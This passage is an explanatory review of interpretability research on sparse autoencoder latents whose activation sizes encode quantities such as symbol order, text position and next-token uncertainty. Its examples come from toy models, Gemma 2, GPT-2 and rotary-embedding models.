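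Suppose the head always gives the first symbol a weight of 0.7 and the second a weight of 0.3. The input "A, B" becomes 0.7A + 0.3B, and "B, A" becomes 0.3A + 0.7B. Both vectors contain the same two features, and neither contains a third feature for order. To output the first symbol, the rest of the model only has to pick the stronger feature. To output the second, it could subtract 0.7 times the symbol it just output and pick the strongest feature left. This also works for "A, A", where subtracting 0.7A leaves 0.3A.

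The same sum can be split into a part that ignores order and a part that depends on it. If $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the two attention weights and $\delta = \alpha_1 - \alpha_2$ is the difference between them, then

$$\alpha_1 a + \alpha_2 b = \tfrac{1}{2}(a + b) + \tfrac{\delta}{2}(a - b)$$

Swapping the symbols leaves $a + b$ unchanged and changes the sign of $a - b$. In the example, $\delta$ is 0.4. If it were 0, both orders would produce the same vector, so the model could not distinguish them.

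*Order by Scale* calls this a relative-magnitude mechanism because only the proportions matter, so 1.4A + 0.6B encodes the same order as 0.7A + 0.3B. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time, can learn an absolute version when they have to memorise and repeat a sequence. In that version, the size of a token's contribution indicates its position. Relative magnitudes survive preprocessing better, because scaling every input vector to length 1 leaves a ratio of 7 to 3 unchanged.

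If A and B have perpendicular directions and an SAE has one latent for each, those latents should output 0.7 and 0.3 for one order and 0.3 and 0.7 for the other. Binarising these outputs turns both pairs into 1 and 1. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes a vector by its set of active latents, so its method would give the two orders the same description.

The SAE's sparsity rule can lose information even before anyone binarises the activations. An L1 penalty of 0.4 turns 0.7 and 0.3 into 0.5 and 0.1, which preserves the order. But a JumpReLU threshold of 0.5 sets the 0.3 to zero, so the SAE loses the second symbol.

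### A latent for the attention difference

The graded-latents study trained SAEs on the toy model and found latents whose activation values, not just whether they are active, correspond to different orderings. In one SAE, a single latent has a correlation of 0.807 with how much more the model attends to the first input than to the second ($\delta$ in the formula above). For 98% of latents, the absolute correlation is below 0.004.

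A latent can correlate with $\delta$ only if $\delta$ varies, so the trained model cannot be using one fixed pair of weights, such as 0.7 and 0.3, for every input. If 0.807 is an ordinary linear correlation, a straight-line prediction from the latent's activation explains only about 65% of the variance in $\delta$.

The gap between 0.807 and 0.004 makes it very unlikely that the latent stood out only by chance in a large dictionary. The correlation is weaker evidence that the latent is graded. A pure detector scored 0.87 in the earlier five-value example, so a latent that only switched on when the first input got much more attention could also reach 0.807.

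The other 98% of latents may still have something to do with order. For example, an imaginary SAE could have one latent per symbol, each of which outputs exactly the weight its symbol received. The table gives the activation of A's latent at two values of $\delta$.

| Attention to first and second symbol | $\delta$ | Activation if A is first | Activation if A is second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
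| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The activation rises with $\delta$ when A comes first and falls by the same amount when A comes second. If A is equally common in both places and at every value of $\delta$, the two effects cancel and the correlation is zero. Yet A's latent still encodes its place, with an activation above 0.5 when A is first and below 0.5 when A is second. So the correlations could be low even if many latents encode order in their magnitudes, each for its own symbol. Correlating each latent with the place of its symbol, on inputs that contain the symbol, would reveal such latents.

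The harder thing to explain is how one latent can track $\delta$ for many different pairs. In the formula, $\delta$ multiplies $a - b$, which points in a different direction for each pair, while a latent has only one encoder direction and one decoder direction. One possibility is that $\delta$ depends on which symbols are in the pair, in which case the latent could track it partly by responding to particular symbols. Another is that the vectors share a component that varies with $\delta$. Transformers commonly add a position vector to each token to mark its place. If this one adds $p_1$ to the first symbol and $p_2$ to the second, then the head's average also contains

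$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p_1 + p_2) + \tfrac{\delta}{2}(p_1 - p_2)$$

whatever the symbols are. A latent along $p_1 - p_2$ would then measure the attention difference for every pair.

This second explanation is speculative, but it would complicate the claim that the model has no separate feature for order. The direction $p_1 - p_2$ would be the same for all inputs, and later layers could use the amount along it to determine which position had received more attention. Whether this is an order feature depends on whether later layers actually use it, which a correlation cannot show.

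### Swapping the outputs

Scaling the latent's activation swapped the order in 49.8% of all the model's outputs, so that an input of "A, B" came out as "B, A". Among outputs where the latent was active, 77.8% swapped. The latent therefore affects the output order and is not just a by-product of the model's computation.

The two percentages also indicate how often the latent fires. Scaling cannot change an activation of zero, so all the swaps must come from inputs on which the latent is active. Dividing 49.8 by 77.8 gives 0.64, so the latent is active for about 64% of outputs, far above the 10% that defines a dense latent. Someone who looked only at whether it fired would see it on most of the time, for no obvious reason.

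On most of the inputs where the edit changes something, it seems to push the model towards the opposite order. The swap rate on those inputs is 77.8%, which erasing the order cannot by itself explain on a balanced set of pairs. If the edit erased the order but left the identities of the two symbols intact, "A, B" and "B, A" would produce the same vector and the same output, which would be wrong for one of them, so half of the outputs would swap. The overall swap rate is close to half, at 49.8%, but it includes inputs where the edit changes nothing.

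Swaps are also a good outcome to measure because they keep both symbols and change only their order, whereas general damage to the vector should often make the model output symbols that were never in the input. However, a disturbance that changed which of two nearly equal weights was larger would also cause a swap, so the comparison with unrelated latents matters here too.

The strength of the swaps as evidence about magnitude depends on the sign of the multiplier. A positive multiplier never turns a latent on or off, so an active latent's binarised activation would be 1 before and after the edit, and any swap would have to come from the change in size. A negative multiplier would take the latent outside its natural range, so the result would be weaker evidence about ordinary magnitudes.

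In the simple picture above, the order reverses when $\delta$ changes sign. If $\delta$ were just the latent's activation, multiplying that activation by a positive number would never change the sign. Positive scaling can therefore reverse the order only if the biases or other latents add an offset. For example, if they contribute −0.5 and the latent's activation is 0.9, the total is 0.4. Reducing the activation to a third of its value brings the total to −0.2, and the symbols change places. The same kind of offset shifts the zero point of a single latent so that it can replace an antipodal pair.

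If the latent measures the attention difference, outputs should swap at the point where an edit makes the two weights equal, so lopsided pairs should need larger edits than balanced ones. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, an edit has to move more than 0.2 from the stronger symbol to the weaker one, while with weights of 0.55 and 0.45, anything above 0.05 is enough. Agreement with this prediction would be stronger evidence for a scale than any single swap rate.

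A single multiplier may be too weak for some pairs, which might explain some of the 22.2% of active cases that did not swap. Another likely reason is that the latents for the individual symbols still carry the original weights.

### From the toy model to language models

The toy model is useful mainly because the researchers already knew how it stored order. They could read the attention weights directly and compare a latent with the quantity the mechanism uses, instead of guessing it from the texts that activate the latent. Together with the scaling experiment, this is convincing evidence that an SAE *can* learn a latent whose magnitude encodes a relationship between inputs.

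This result is weak evidence of how often SAEs encode order in a single latent, because the correlation and the swap rates describe one latent in one SAE. Another SAE trained on the same vectors might divide the information differently, for example between two antipodal latents or among the latents for individual symbols, and still reconstruct the vectors about equally well.

Small transformers do not always use relative magnitude either. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* examines a two-layer attention-only transformer trained on a synthetic retrieval task, similar to reading "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London." and matching each person with the right city. The model solves its task perfectly. Its first layer writes an address and a separate payload at each fact's slot. The address is approximately the sum of an entity part and a relation part, and the payload holds the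 answer. For the sentence about Alice, the address would be roughly "Alice" plus "lives in", and the payload would be "Paris". The second layer compares a question with these addresses and retrieves the payload whose address matches.

An address like this can work without graded strengths, because the directions of its parts identify the fact. A difference between the tasks may explain the different solutions. In the retrieval task, each fact has its own slot, so Alice's city and Bob's city do not have to share one vector. The copying task combines two interchangeable symbols in one weighted sum, and unequal weights are a simple way to distinguish them. Language models have many attention heads and token positions, so they have the capacity for either solution or for additive matrix binding.

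*Order by Scale* presents its result as a controlled demonstration in a constrained setting, and leaves it to future work to remove those constraints and look for the mechanism in large language models.

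## Distance from text boundaries and output uncertainty in Gemma 2

Full-size language models have no known attention difference to compare a latent with, so researchers have to guess which quantity a latent might carry and then test the guess. Sun and colleagues did this for the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, using a public collection of SAEs with about 16,000 latents per layer. Dense latents fire on 10% to 50% of tokens, so the texts that activate them are too varied to make them easy to explain. Two of the groups that Sun and colleagues identified carry quantities. One tracks the current token's distance from a boundary in the text, and the other is linked to the model's uncertainty about the next token.

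### Distance from a full stop, a line break or the start

Sun and colleagues tested for position tracking on 5,000 stretches of text, each 1,024 tokens long. For every token, they counted the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the beginning of the input, as stand-ins for the start of the sentence, the paragraph and the context. They computed the rank correlation between each distance and the residual stream's projection onto each dense latent's decoder direction. They counted a latent as tracking a distance if the correlation was above 0.4 or below −0.4.

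The scores fell into clear groups of outliers. Latents for sentence and paragraph position are prominent before layer 10, while latents for position in the whole context appear throughout the model. Sun and colleagues think it makes sense that these latents are dense, because position is relevant to every prediction. Predicting a full stop requires information about how far into the sentence the current token is, so a model might keep that information along one consistent direction at every token.

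In layer 5, for example, latent 4341 activates at the beginnings of sentences and latent 8680 at the beginnings of paragraphs, while latent 697 tracks position in the context. A projection that is highest at a boundary and falls afterwards correlates negatively with distance, so the cut-off applies to the absolute value of the correlation.

How much does a correlation of 0.4 establish? It is far too large to be chance. Even if each of the 5,000 texts counted as a single independent observation, correlations for an unrelated direction would have a standard deviation of only 0.014. But a direction can pass the cut-off without measuring distance. Suppose a projection is high over the first fraction $p$ of every context, lower afterwards, and otherwise just noise. Its rank correlation with position then has the size

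$$|\rho| = 3p(1-p)$$

A direction that only separated the first 16% of the context (about 164 of 1,024 tokens) from the rest would score just above 0.4, and one that only separated the first half from the second would score 0.75. Passing the 0.4 cut-off is therefore good evidence that a direction depends on position, but weak evidence that it distinguishes, say, token 300 from token 600. Tuning curves would show whether it does. The layer-5 examples can't show this, because a direction that only detected the start of a sentence would also activate there.

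The three distances are also hard to separate. Most paragraphs end with a full stop and then a line break, so the distances from the two restart at almost the same token and rise together until the next full stop. In a paragraph of $m$ equally long sentences, the correlation between them is about $1/m$. If every paragraph had two sentences, a latent that tracked paragraph position perfectly would have a correlation of about 0.5 with sentence position, and would also count as a sentence latent. Sun and colleagues found that latents with high scores for full stops tend to have high scores for line breaks. Their chart of latent types by layer labels most latents that score high on both as sentence latents, so it probably undercounts paragraph latents.

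When Sun and colleagues added line breaks that changed only the formatting, latent 8680 did not respond to them. They concluded that its direction tracks real paragraph breaks, and that distance from the last line break is just a proxy. Using the proxy would understate how well such a latent tracks position in a paragraph. In text with a line break every ten words, the count would restart on every line while the latent kept tracking distance from the paragraph break, so the correlation would drop. However, the demonstration covers only one latent and does not show how the model detects a real paragraph break. If the model relies on a change of topic, the latent depends partly on content as well as on a count of tokens.

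Latent 4341 is especially strong on topic sentences, whereas a pure measure of sentence position would have the same value at the first word of every sentence. Topic sentences often open paragraphs, so this pattern would be expected if the latent's direction mixed sentence position with paragraph position. Sun and colleagues consider such mixtures likely for dense latents in general.

### One axis, two latents

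These correlations describe projections, and a latent's own activations can look quite different. In an invented example, the projection onto a direction falls steadily through a 40-token sentence. One latent reads and writes along that direction, its partner does the same along the opposite direction, and both have a threshold of 2.

| Tokens since full stop | Projection | Latent | Partner | Rebuilt by the pair |
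|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 24 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 32 | −3 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| 40 | −5 | 0 | 5 | −5 |

The projection has a rank correlation of −1 with distance, while the latent's activation has a rank correlation of −0.85 and is zero in two thirds of the rows. In the middle of the sentence, neither latent fires, although the residual stream still distinguishes token 16 from token 24. Looking only at activations would therefore give the false impression that the model does not represent position there. Recomputing the published correlations with real activations, for each latent alone and for each pair, would show how much of the scale the SAE preserves.

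The table also shows how a distance, which is never negative, can need a pair of latents. The projection can be nonzero when the distance is zero. In this example the projection crosses zero at token 20, so one latent covers the early part of the sentence and the other covers the late part.

The antipodality score, the product of encoder and decoder similarities, can be used to find such partners. Dense latents scored high in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, in several layers of Gemma 2 2B and in one layer of GPT-2, so the pattern does not depend on one training method. An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that paired latents never fire together, as expected if they cover opposite sides of a single line.

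An antipodal pair does not necessarily encode a continuous quantity. In the middle layers, Sun and colleagues found pairs that seem to mark which of two topics is current, with the topics changing from text to text. In one text, latent 7541 of layer 12 fired on facts about a casino, and its partner, latent 2009, fired on the search for a buyer. In another, the same two latents fired on healthcare and on a press conference. Steering the model along some of these directions often shifted its continuation towards the matching topic. For these pairs, the sign of the projection may carry most of the information and its size little, so binarising the two activations might lose almost nothing, whereas binarising the position pairs would lose the scale.

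Nor are the individual directions necessarily the ones the model uses. Suppose the model stores two quantities, $u$ and $v$, along two perpendicular directions, and both are nonzero at almost every token. An SAE can represent them with two antipodal pairs, which means two active latents per token. If we turn both axes by 45 degrees, the pairs carry

$$\frac{u+v}{\sqrt{2}} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{u-v}{\sqrt{2}}$$

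instead. The reconstruction is the same and there are still two active latents per token, so a rule that counts active latents has no reason to prefer one version. With rare features the same rotation would be expensive, because it would take two latents to represent a feature that one latent could represent alone. Sparsity picks out the right axes only when the features are sparse.

This fits another result in *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. SAEs trained from different random initial weights learn different dense latents, but these span much the same subspace. If $u$ is distance from the full stop and $v$ is distance from the paragraph break, one SAE might have a separate latent for each, while another might have two latents that each mix $u$ and $v$. The mixed latents would not be evidence that the model confuses sentences with paragraphs.

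Setting the wrong number of active latents can also cause mixing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, trained SAEs on synthetic data with five known features, of which two were active on average. An SAE that allowed 2 active latents per input recovered the features exactly. One that allowed 1.8 mixed correlated features, even though it had started at the correct solution. In a larger version with 50 features, the mixed dictionary had a lower reconstruction error than the correct one (2.73 versus 4.88), so training favoured the mixed dictionary.

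For SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, they found that classification from a few latents worked best with around 200 active latents per token, while many public SAEs have fewer than 100. They did not study position latents, but sentence and paragraph position are correlated, so an overly sparse SAE would probably blend the two.

### Uncertainty about the next token

Position is a fact about the text. The other quantity is a fact about the model's output. A language model assigns a probability $p_i$ to every possible next token, and the entropy of those probabilities,

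$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

is high when they are spread over many tokens and near zero when one token has almost all of the probability.

A transformer can change the entropy of its output distribution by changing the length of its residual vector. Just before the output, Gemma 2 applies RMSNorm, which divides this vector by its root-mean-square size, giving every vector the same length apart from some learned scaling. The unembedding matrix then converts the result into one score per token, and these scores determine the probabilities. A few directions in the residual stream have almost no effect on the scores. If the model adds a large component along one of them, the vector gets longer, RMSNorm divides by a larger number, and every other component shrinks.

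Suppose the part of the vector that affects the scores has length 3, and gives one token a score 3 points above its only rival. That token's probability is then 95%. Adding a component of length 4 along a direction that does not affect the scores raises the vector's length from 3 to 5. After normalisation, the gap between the two tokens is $3 \times 3/5 = 1.8$, and the higher-scoring token's probability falls to 86%. The entropy more than doubles, from 0.19 to 0.41, although the same token still has the higher score.

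Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found individual "entropy neurons" that work this way in several models, including GPT-2 and LLaMA2 7B. To test the mechanism, they fixed a neuron at its average value and measured the change in the model's loss twice, once with the normalisation free to respond and once with its scale frozen. Freezing the scale made no significant difference for 100 randomly selected neurons but a substantial difference for six entropy neurons, in some cases leaving only a small fraction of the effect.

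Sun and colleagues looked for the same mechanism among SAE latents in layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, they computed the share of its encoder direction that lies in the ten directions with the least effect on the scores. This share was below 0.2 for 99.6% of latents. Three quarters of the other 0.4% were dense, and these dense ones made up 40% of all the dense latents in that SAE. The texts that activated them had no obvious theme, which is unsurprising if they respond to how predictable the next word is.

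To see what these latents do, Sun and colleagues took those with a share above 0.3, one from each antipodal pair. They replaced the residual stream's component along each latent's decoder direction with the constant component from the SAE's decoder bias, then measured the change in the model's output entropy. Some latents had a much larger effect than 50 random control latents, and latent 14325 had by far the largest. It forms an antipodal pair with latent 13748, and their combined activation correlates strongly with output entropy. Removing the pair's direction lowered the entropy, but by much less when they froze the RMSNorm scale.

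This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the position latents because it includes an intervention and a test of the mechanism. The correlation alone would be hard to interpret. A direction that raises entropy whenever the model writes along it will correlate with entropy whether or not it also encodes an estimate of uncertainty that other parts of the model could use. The frozen-scale test suggests that the pair at least partly sets the model's confidence.

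The ablation tried only one replacement value, but RMSNorm makes a definite prediction that a dose-response test could check. If the other components have combined length $c$ and the amount along the pair's direction is $n$, the vector's length is

$$\sqrt{c^2 + n^2}$$

Because $n$ is squared, what the pair represents depends on where it is centred. If it is centred on $n = 0$, both latents make the vector longer and should raise entropy, regardless of the projection's sign. If $n$ is normally 4 and varies between 3 and 5, one latent makes the vector longer and the other makes it shorter, so the pair forms a single scale from confident to unsure. Such a large offset is plausible because the directions that barely affect the scores account for a substantial part of the residual stream's length. Plotting entropy against each latent separately would distinguish the two cases.

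The result also does not hold for every latent that points this way, since ablating some of them had a negligible effect on entropy. Sun and colleagues speculate that these latents carry other internal signals, such as one involved in attention sinks (tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their content).

### The dispute over artefacts

*Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, another workshop paper that preceded Sun and colleagues' study, describes it as an open question whether dense latents are an unwanted product of training or represent signals that really are dense. If they are a product of training, a correlation with position might be weak evidence about how the language model works, and it would make sense to train SAEs without them.

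A team at Google DeepMind tried that. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues pointed out that the usual JumpReLU penalty depends only on the average number of active latents. One latent that fires on half of all tokens costs as much as ten that each fire on 5%. They added a term that grows with the square of the firing frequency $p_i$, which one can write as

$$\lambda \sum_i \left( p_i + \frac{p_i^2}{p_0} \right)$$

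where $p_0$ is the frequency at which the new term becomes as large as the old one. With $p_0 = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the latent that fires half the time now costs 3, and the ten rarer ones cost 0.75 in total.

On the instruction-tuned version of the larger Gemma 2 9B, the new penalty largely eliminated latents that fire on more than about 10% of tokens, while reconstruction got only slightly worse. With each latent weighted by how often it fires, automatic interpretability scores tended to be higher than for standard JumpReLU SAEs.

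Smith and colleagues were unsure whether they had improved anything, although the trade-off looks good. Dense latents might represent meaningful directions that nobody has interpreted yet. The penalty might also just split each dense latent into several rarer ones that are no easier to understand, and the penalties of 3 and 0.75 show how strong that incentive is. A reader made a similar objection in a comment on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the work that describes the penalty. If dense latents are the axes of a subspace that is always active, splitting them could take the SAE further from the model's own features even as interpretability scores rise. This is a serious worry for a quantity such as sentence position, because splitting would divide a single scale into separate pieces that are each easy to label.

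A small loss in reconstruction could therefore mean either that the dense latents contained little information or that other latents came to encode what they contained.

The retraining test is more informative. Sun and colleagues trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents, whereas it should have had many if the training procedure produced them regardless of its input. As a control, they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, and dense latents still appeared. The result was the same for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training did not remove dense latents, since their number levelled off within roughly the first 100,000 steps.

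This is convincing evidence that dense latents depend on something in the activations, but it's less clear what. The dense subspace may account for much more of the activations' variance than the control subspace, and an SAE might learn dense latents for any direction with enough variance, meaningful or not. Sun and colleagues checked a simple version of this idea and found that only one antipodal pair reconstructs most of the direction with the greatest variance. The other dense latents do not lie mainly in the top five such directions. A control subspace with the same total variance would be a stricter comparison.

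Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on the penalty and also on the dense-latents paper, which criticises attempts to remove dense latents with ad hoc penalties.

In April 2025, Brian Chen and Josh Batson of Anthropic studied dense features in a different kind of network, a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each help predict the outputs of several layers. They examined the ten densest of its 30 million features and found plausible interpretations for six, mostly related to tokenization and grammar, such as content words, newlines and commas. They had expected the dense features in such a large transcoder to split into rarer parts. Because these had not split, they suspected that all ten have some interpretable role. Ten features are a small sample, and a plausible label is weaker evidence than an ablation, but the result makes it harder to dismiss dense features as noise.

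They found no antipodal pairs, however. The two features with the most nearly opposite meanings, one for places where a sentence is unlikely to end and one for places where a sentence or clause might end, had a cosine similarity of only −0.14. This doesn't contradict the results for SAEs. An SAE has to reconstruct the vector it reads, so if a projection can be negative, some latent has to write in the negative direction. A transcoder has to predict what a component *writes*, and a component's response late in a sentence need not be the reverse of its response early on. For example, it might promote capital letters near the start and full stops near the end, which aren't opposite effects. So it makes sense to search for antipodal partners in SAEs, but a transcoder could represent both ends of a scale without them.

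Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some of the others are noisy sums of sparse features. The share they explain depends on cut-offs, such as the 0.4 for position, that they chose as reasonable values for illustration. But their tests could find only the quantities they had thought to compute, so a dense latent that tracked the number of unclosed brackets, for example, would have gone unexplained. They also looked for position only among dense latents, and with a rank correlation, so they would have missed a bank of tuned latents.

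## Token position in GPT-2

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, provides an early example of a bank of tuned latents. The quantity is a token's position in the input, counted from 0. GPT-2 learns one vector for each of its 1,024 positions and adds it to the token's own vector before the first layer, so token $t$ at position $p$ enters the model as

$$x = E_t + P_p$$

*Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs* (Chughtai and Lau, 2024) examines an SAE that takes this sum as input, before attention adds information from other tokens. The SAE comes from Joseph Bloom's public release, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. It has 24,576 latents and was trained on texts 128 tokens long.

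GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so there are only about 6.4 million possible inputs at these 128 positions, and Chughtai and Lau could run the SAE on all of them. This removes sampling noise. It also removes the most obvious confound, that some words are more common at the start of real text, because every token appears once at every position. The drawback is that tokens that were very rare in the SAE's training data count as much as "the".

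To find latents for position, they gave each latent $i$ a position score:

$$S_i = \max_p \; \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} f_i(t, p)$$

where $T$ is the set of all tokens. The score is the height of the highest point on the latent's tuning curve. It separates position latents from token latents because a token latent responds to so few tokens. If a latent outputs 5 on ten tokens and 0 on the other 50,000 or so, its average is only 0.001 at every position. The score would work less well in later layers, where a dense latent could have a high average at every position without tracking position at all. The variance of the tuning curve would be a safer measure there.

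The scores dropped off quickly, and only about 50 latents, or 0.2% of the dictionary, were positional. Their activations barely changed with the token. This was not guaranteed. Before the ReLU, a latent with encoder direction $w$ and bias $b$ computes

$$w \cdot E_t + w \cdot P_p + b$$

so it could easily require both a certain token and a certain position, and fire on "the" only among the first ten tokens, for example. Chughtai and Lau found no overlap between position latents and token latents at layer 0. They don't expect this to hold in later layers, because attention mixes the two kinds of information.

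### Reading a position from 50 latents

Most of the position latents fire over a range of neighbouring positions, but each of the first few positions has at least one latent to itself. Chughtai and Lau think there are so few position latents because neighbouring position vectors have very high cosine similarity. A separate latent for position 41 would improve the reconstruction very little if the latents for nearby positions already point in almost the same direction. They suspect that a wider SAE would divide the positions more finely, and that the number of position latents would grow predictably with width.

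When there are fewer latents than positions, the sizes of the activations matter. Suppose one latent peaks at position 40 and another at 44, and their activations are 3 and 1 at position 41, 2 and 2 at position 42, and 1 and 3 at position 43. Binarising the activations would make all three positions look the same, but averaging the two peak positions, weighted by activation, recovers each one.

Overlapping ranges can't fully make up for the lost activation sizes. If each of 50 latents fires over one unbroken range, the set of active latents changes only where a range starts or ends. That happens at most 100 times, so there are at most 101 different sets for 128 positions, too few to identify every position by which latents fire.

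*Previous-token heads*, which attend to the token just before the current one, provide some evidence on whether the sizes preserve position to within a single token. Attention compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token, so such a head needs queries and keys that distinguish neighbouring positions. *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads* describes SAEs trained on these vectors. In a two-layer attention-only model, an SAE with 256 latents had nearly one latent per position, covering more than 120 of 128 positions. The query latent for position 40 matched the key latent for position 39, as expected for a previous-token head.

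In GPT-2 small, the latents for a previous-token head were much broader, each spread over 10 to 20 positions. Changing the SAE's width from 128 to 16,384 latents, varying the sparsity penalty and training for longer did not make them narrower. Yet queries and keys rebuilt from these latents made the head attend to the previous token, so together the latents must preserve differences of about one position. This check used a single short prompt repeated three times, so it does not show how precise the code is over a long text.

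### What happens after 128 tokens

GPT-2 small accepts 1,024 tokens, but the SAE's training covered only the first 128 positions. Chughtai and Lau found that past that point, its reconstructions were worse than a random vector of similar length. Latents for early positions fired again at late ones, so using them to read position would place a late token near the start. Token latents also misfired, including one that normally responds to arrows such as "->" but fired on the word fragment "leep" late in the text.

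A token latent can fire on the wrong tokens at positions beyond those seen in training, because the encoder adds a position term to the token term. Suppose $w \cdot E_t + b$ is 3 for arrows and −1 for most other tokens, and $w \cdot P_p$ is close to 0 at every position in training. The latent then fires only on arrows at those positions. Training doesn't constrain $w \cdot P_p$ at later positions. If it is 1.5 at position 400, the latent outputs 4.5 on arrows and 0.5 on most other tokens.

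The early-position latents may fire again partly because of the shape of the position vectors. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, a later forum study of GPT-2 small, cites Yedidia's (2023) finding that these vectors form a helix with roughly two turns over the 1,024 positions. Positions about 512 apart would be close together in the directions where the helix turns. This could explain some of the false readings in the second half of the range, but not the failures soon after position 128.

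A tuning curve drawn from the first 128 positions would show none of this, and the latents would seem to measure position cleanly. Tests of a quantity therefore need to cover the full range on which people will use the SAE. Chughtai and Lau suggest that a little more training on longer texts might fix the problem. Their explanation may also apply less to deeper layers, because the residual stream's vectors grow much longer while the position embedding is added only once, at the start.

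### Position neurons and deeper layers

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues had already found individual neurons that track position in GPT-2. Their paper, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), compared copies of GPT-2 trained from five different random starting points and looked for neurons that fire on the same inputs in each. These included position neurons, concentrated in layers 0 to 2. Gurnee and colleagues were somewhat surprised that these neurons exist, because the model could have learned the same output directly as part of its position embedding.

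They followed a procedure from *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023), a study of Meta's OPT models, which measures the mutual information between a neuron being active and its position:

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[ r_p \log\frac{r_p}{r} + (1-r_p)\log\frac{1-r_p}{1-r}\right]$$

Here $T$ is the number of positions, $r_p$ is how often the neuron is active at position $p$, and $r$ is how often it is active overall. With natural logarithms, a neuron that is always on in the first half of the text and always off in the second scores 0.69. The study's cut-off was 0.05, which a neuron could reach by firing 66% of the time in the first half and 34% in the second. The measure treats each activation as either on or off, so a neuron that was always active, with an activation that grew steadily with position, would score 0.

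Some neurons in the OPT results fit the yes-or-no description well. In the second layer of the 125-million-parameter model, ten neurons each switch fully on and off over set ranges of positions. Their ranges follow a similar pattern, shifted from one neuron to the next, and together they cover all 2,048 positions. A neuron that switches on and off several times can contribute to many combinations, so ten neurons can cover more positions than the SAE's 50 latents do. SAE training would do little to encourage this code, because the code needs several units to be active at once.

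The switching neurons were absent from the larger OPT models, whose positional neurons followed broader patterns, such as being active only before or after some point. A small model trained without position embeddings also had neurons of this broader type. In a model with position embeddings, the switching neurons appeared only late in training, between 150,000 and 300,000 batches.

The forum study used TopK SAEs to track position through all 12 layers of GPT-2 small. It averaged the activations of all latents at each position instead of picking out individual position latents. In most layers, this average rose and fell twice over the 1,024 positions, which fits the two turns of the helix. Setting the position embeddings to zero or shuffling them removed the pattern, so it probably comes from those embeddings, although both changes also damaged the model's predictions.

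In layers 1 to 3, the average rose and fell four times instead of twice. The study's author speculates that this doubling is linked to a separate set of position latents in the early layers. Antipodal pairs would be a simpler explanation. If the helix contributes $\cos\theta$ along some direction, a single latent outputs $\max(\cos\theta, 0)$ and peaks once per turn. A pair of opposite latents outputs

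$$\max(\cos\theta, 0) + \max(-\cos\theta, 0) = |\cos\theta|$$

in total, which peaks twice per turn. Comparing encoder and decoder directions in those layers would test this.

The same study measured how much the learned latents depend on the training text. At layer 8, counting every kind of latent, SAEs trained on different datasets shared 6% to 29% of their latents, while two that differed only in their random starting weights shared about 55%. Position latents at layer 0 should be much more stable, because any collection of 128-token texts contains the same 128 position vectors equally often.

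### Rotary position embeddings

Most recent open language models do not add position vectors at all. They use *rotary position embeddings* (RoPE), which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. If $R(m)$ is the rotation for position $m$, the attention score between a query $q$ at position $m$ and a key $k$ at position $n$ depends on

$$\big(R(m)\,q\big)\cdot\big(R(n)\,k\big) = q^{\top} R(n-m)\, k$$

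so only the distance between the two tokens matters. The vector that enters the first layer contains just the token, and an SAE at layer 0 has no position to find. There are also no unfamiliar position vectors past the training length. Chughtai and Lau note that SAEs trained on Pythia, a family of rotary models, do not seem to fail on long texts in the same way.

Rotary models still have information about absolute position in a text. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) traces this to two sources. One is the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Attention weights add up to 1, so each weight tends to be smaller when there are more tokens to attend to. In the simplest case, a head attends equally to every available token, and the first token gets a weight of $1/(p+1)$ at position $p$. That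 weight is 0.2 at position 4 and 0.1 at position 9, but it barely changes between positions 100 and 101. If the first token is always the same start marker, it contributes a vector with a fixed direction and a length that shrinks as the text goes on, which a graded latent could detect.

The other source is the residual stream, which develops components that vary with position. They arise partly because the first token can attend only to itself. If that token is always the same start marker, its vector is identical in every text, so later tokens can use it as a fixed reference.

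Ruscio and colleagues measured how much absolute position improves a prediction of attention scores that already accounts for the distance between the tokens. In Llama-3.2-3B, absolute position explained an additional 0.296 of the variance for the first five tokens, 0.032 for positions 12 to 24, and 0.003 beyond position 200. An SAE on such a model might therefore have precise latents for the first few positions and little that encodes later ones.

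Removing the single direction that best predicts position from the residual stream of the smaller Llama-3.2-1B reduced the effect of absolute position by only 3%. The residual stream accounts for only about 18% of the effect in that model, so 3% is about a sixth of what removing all of the stream's position information could achieve. This makes the result weaker evidence against a single graded latent than the 3% figure alone would suggest, but most of the stream's position information still seems to lie along other directions.

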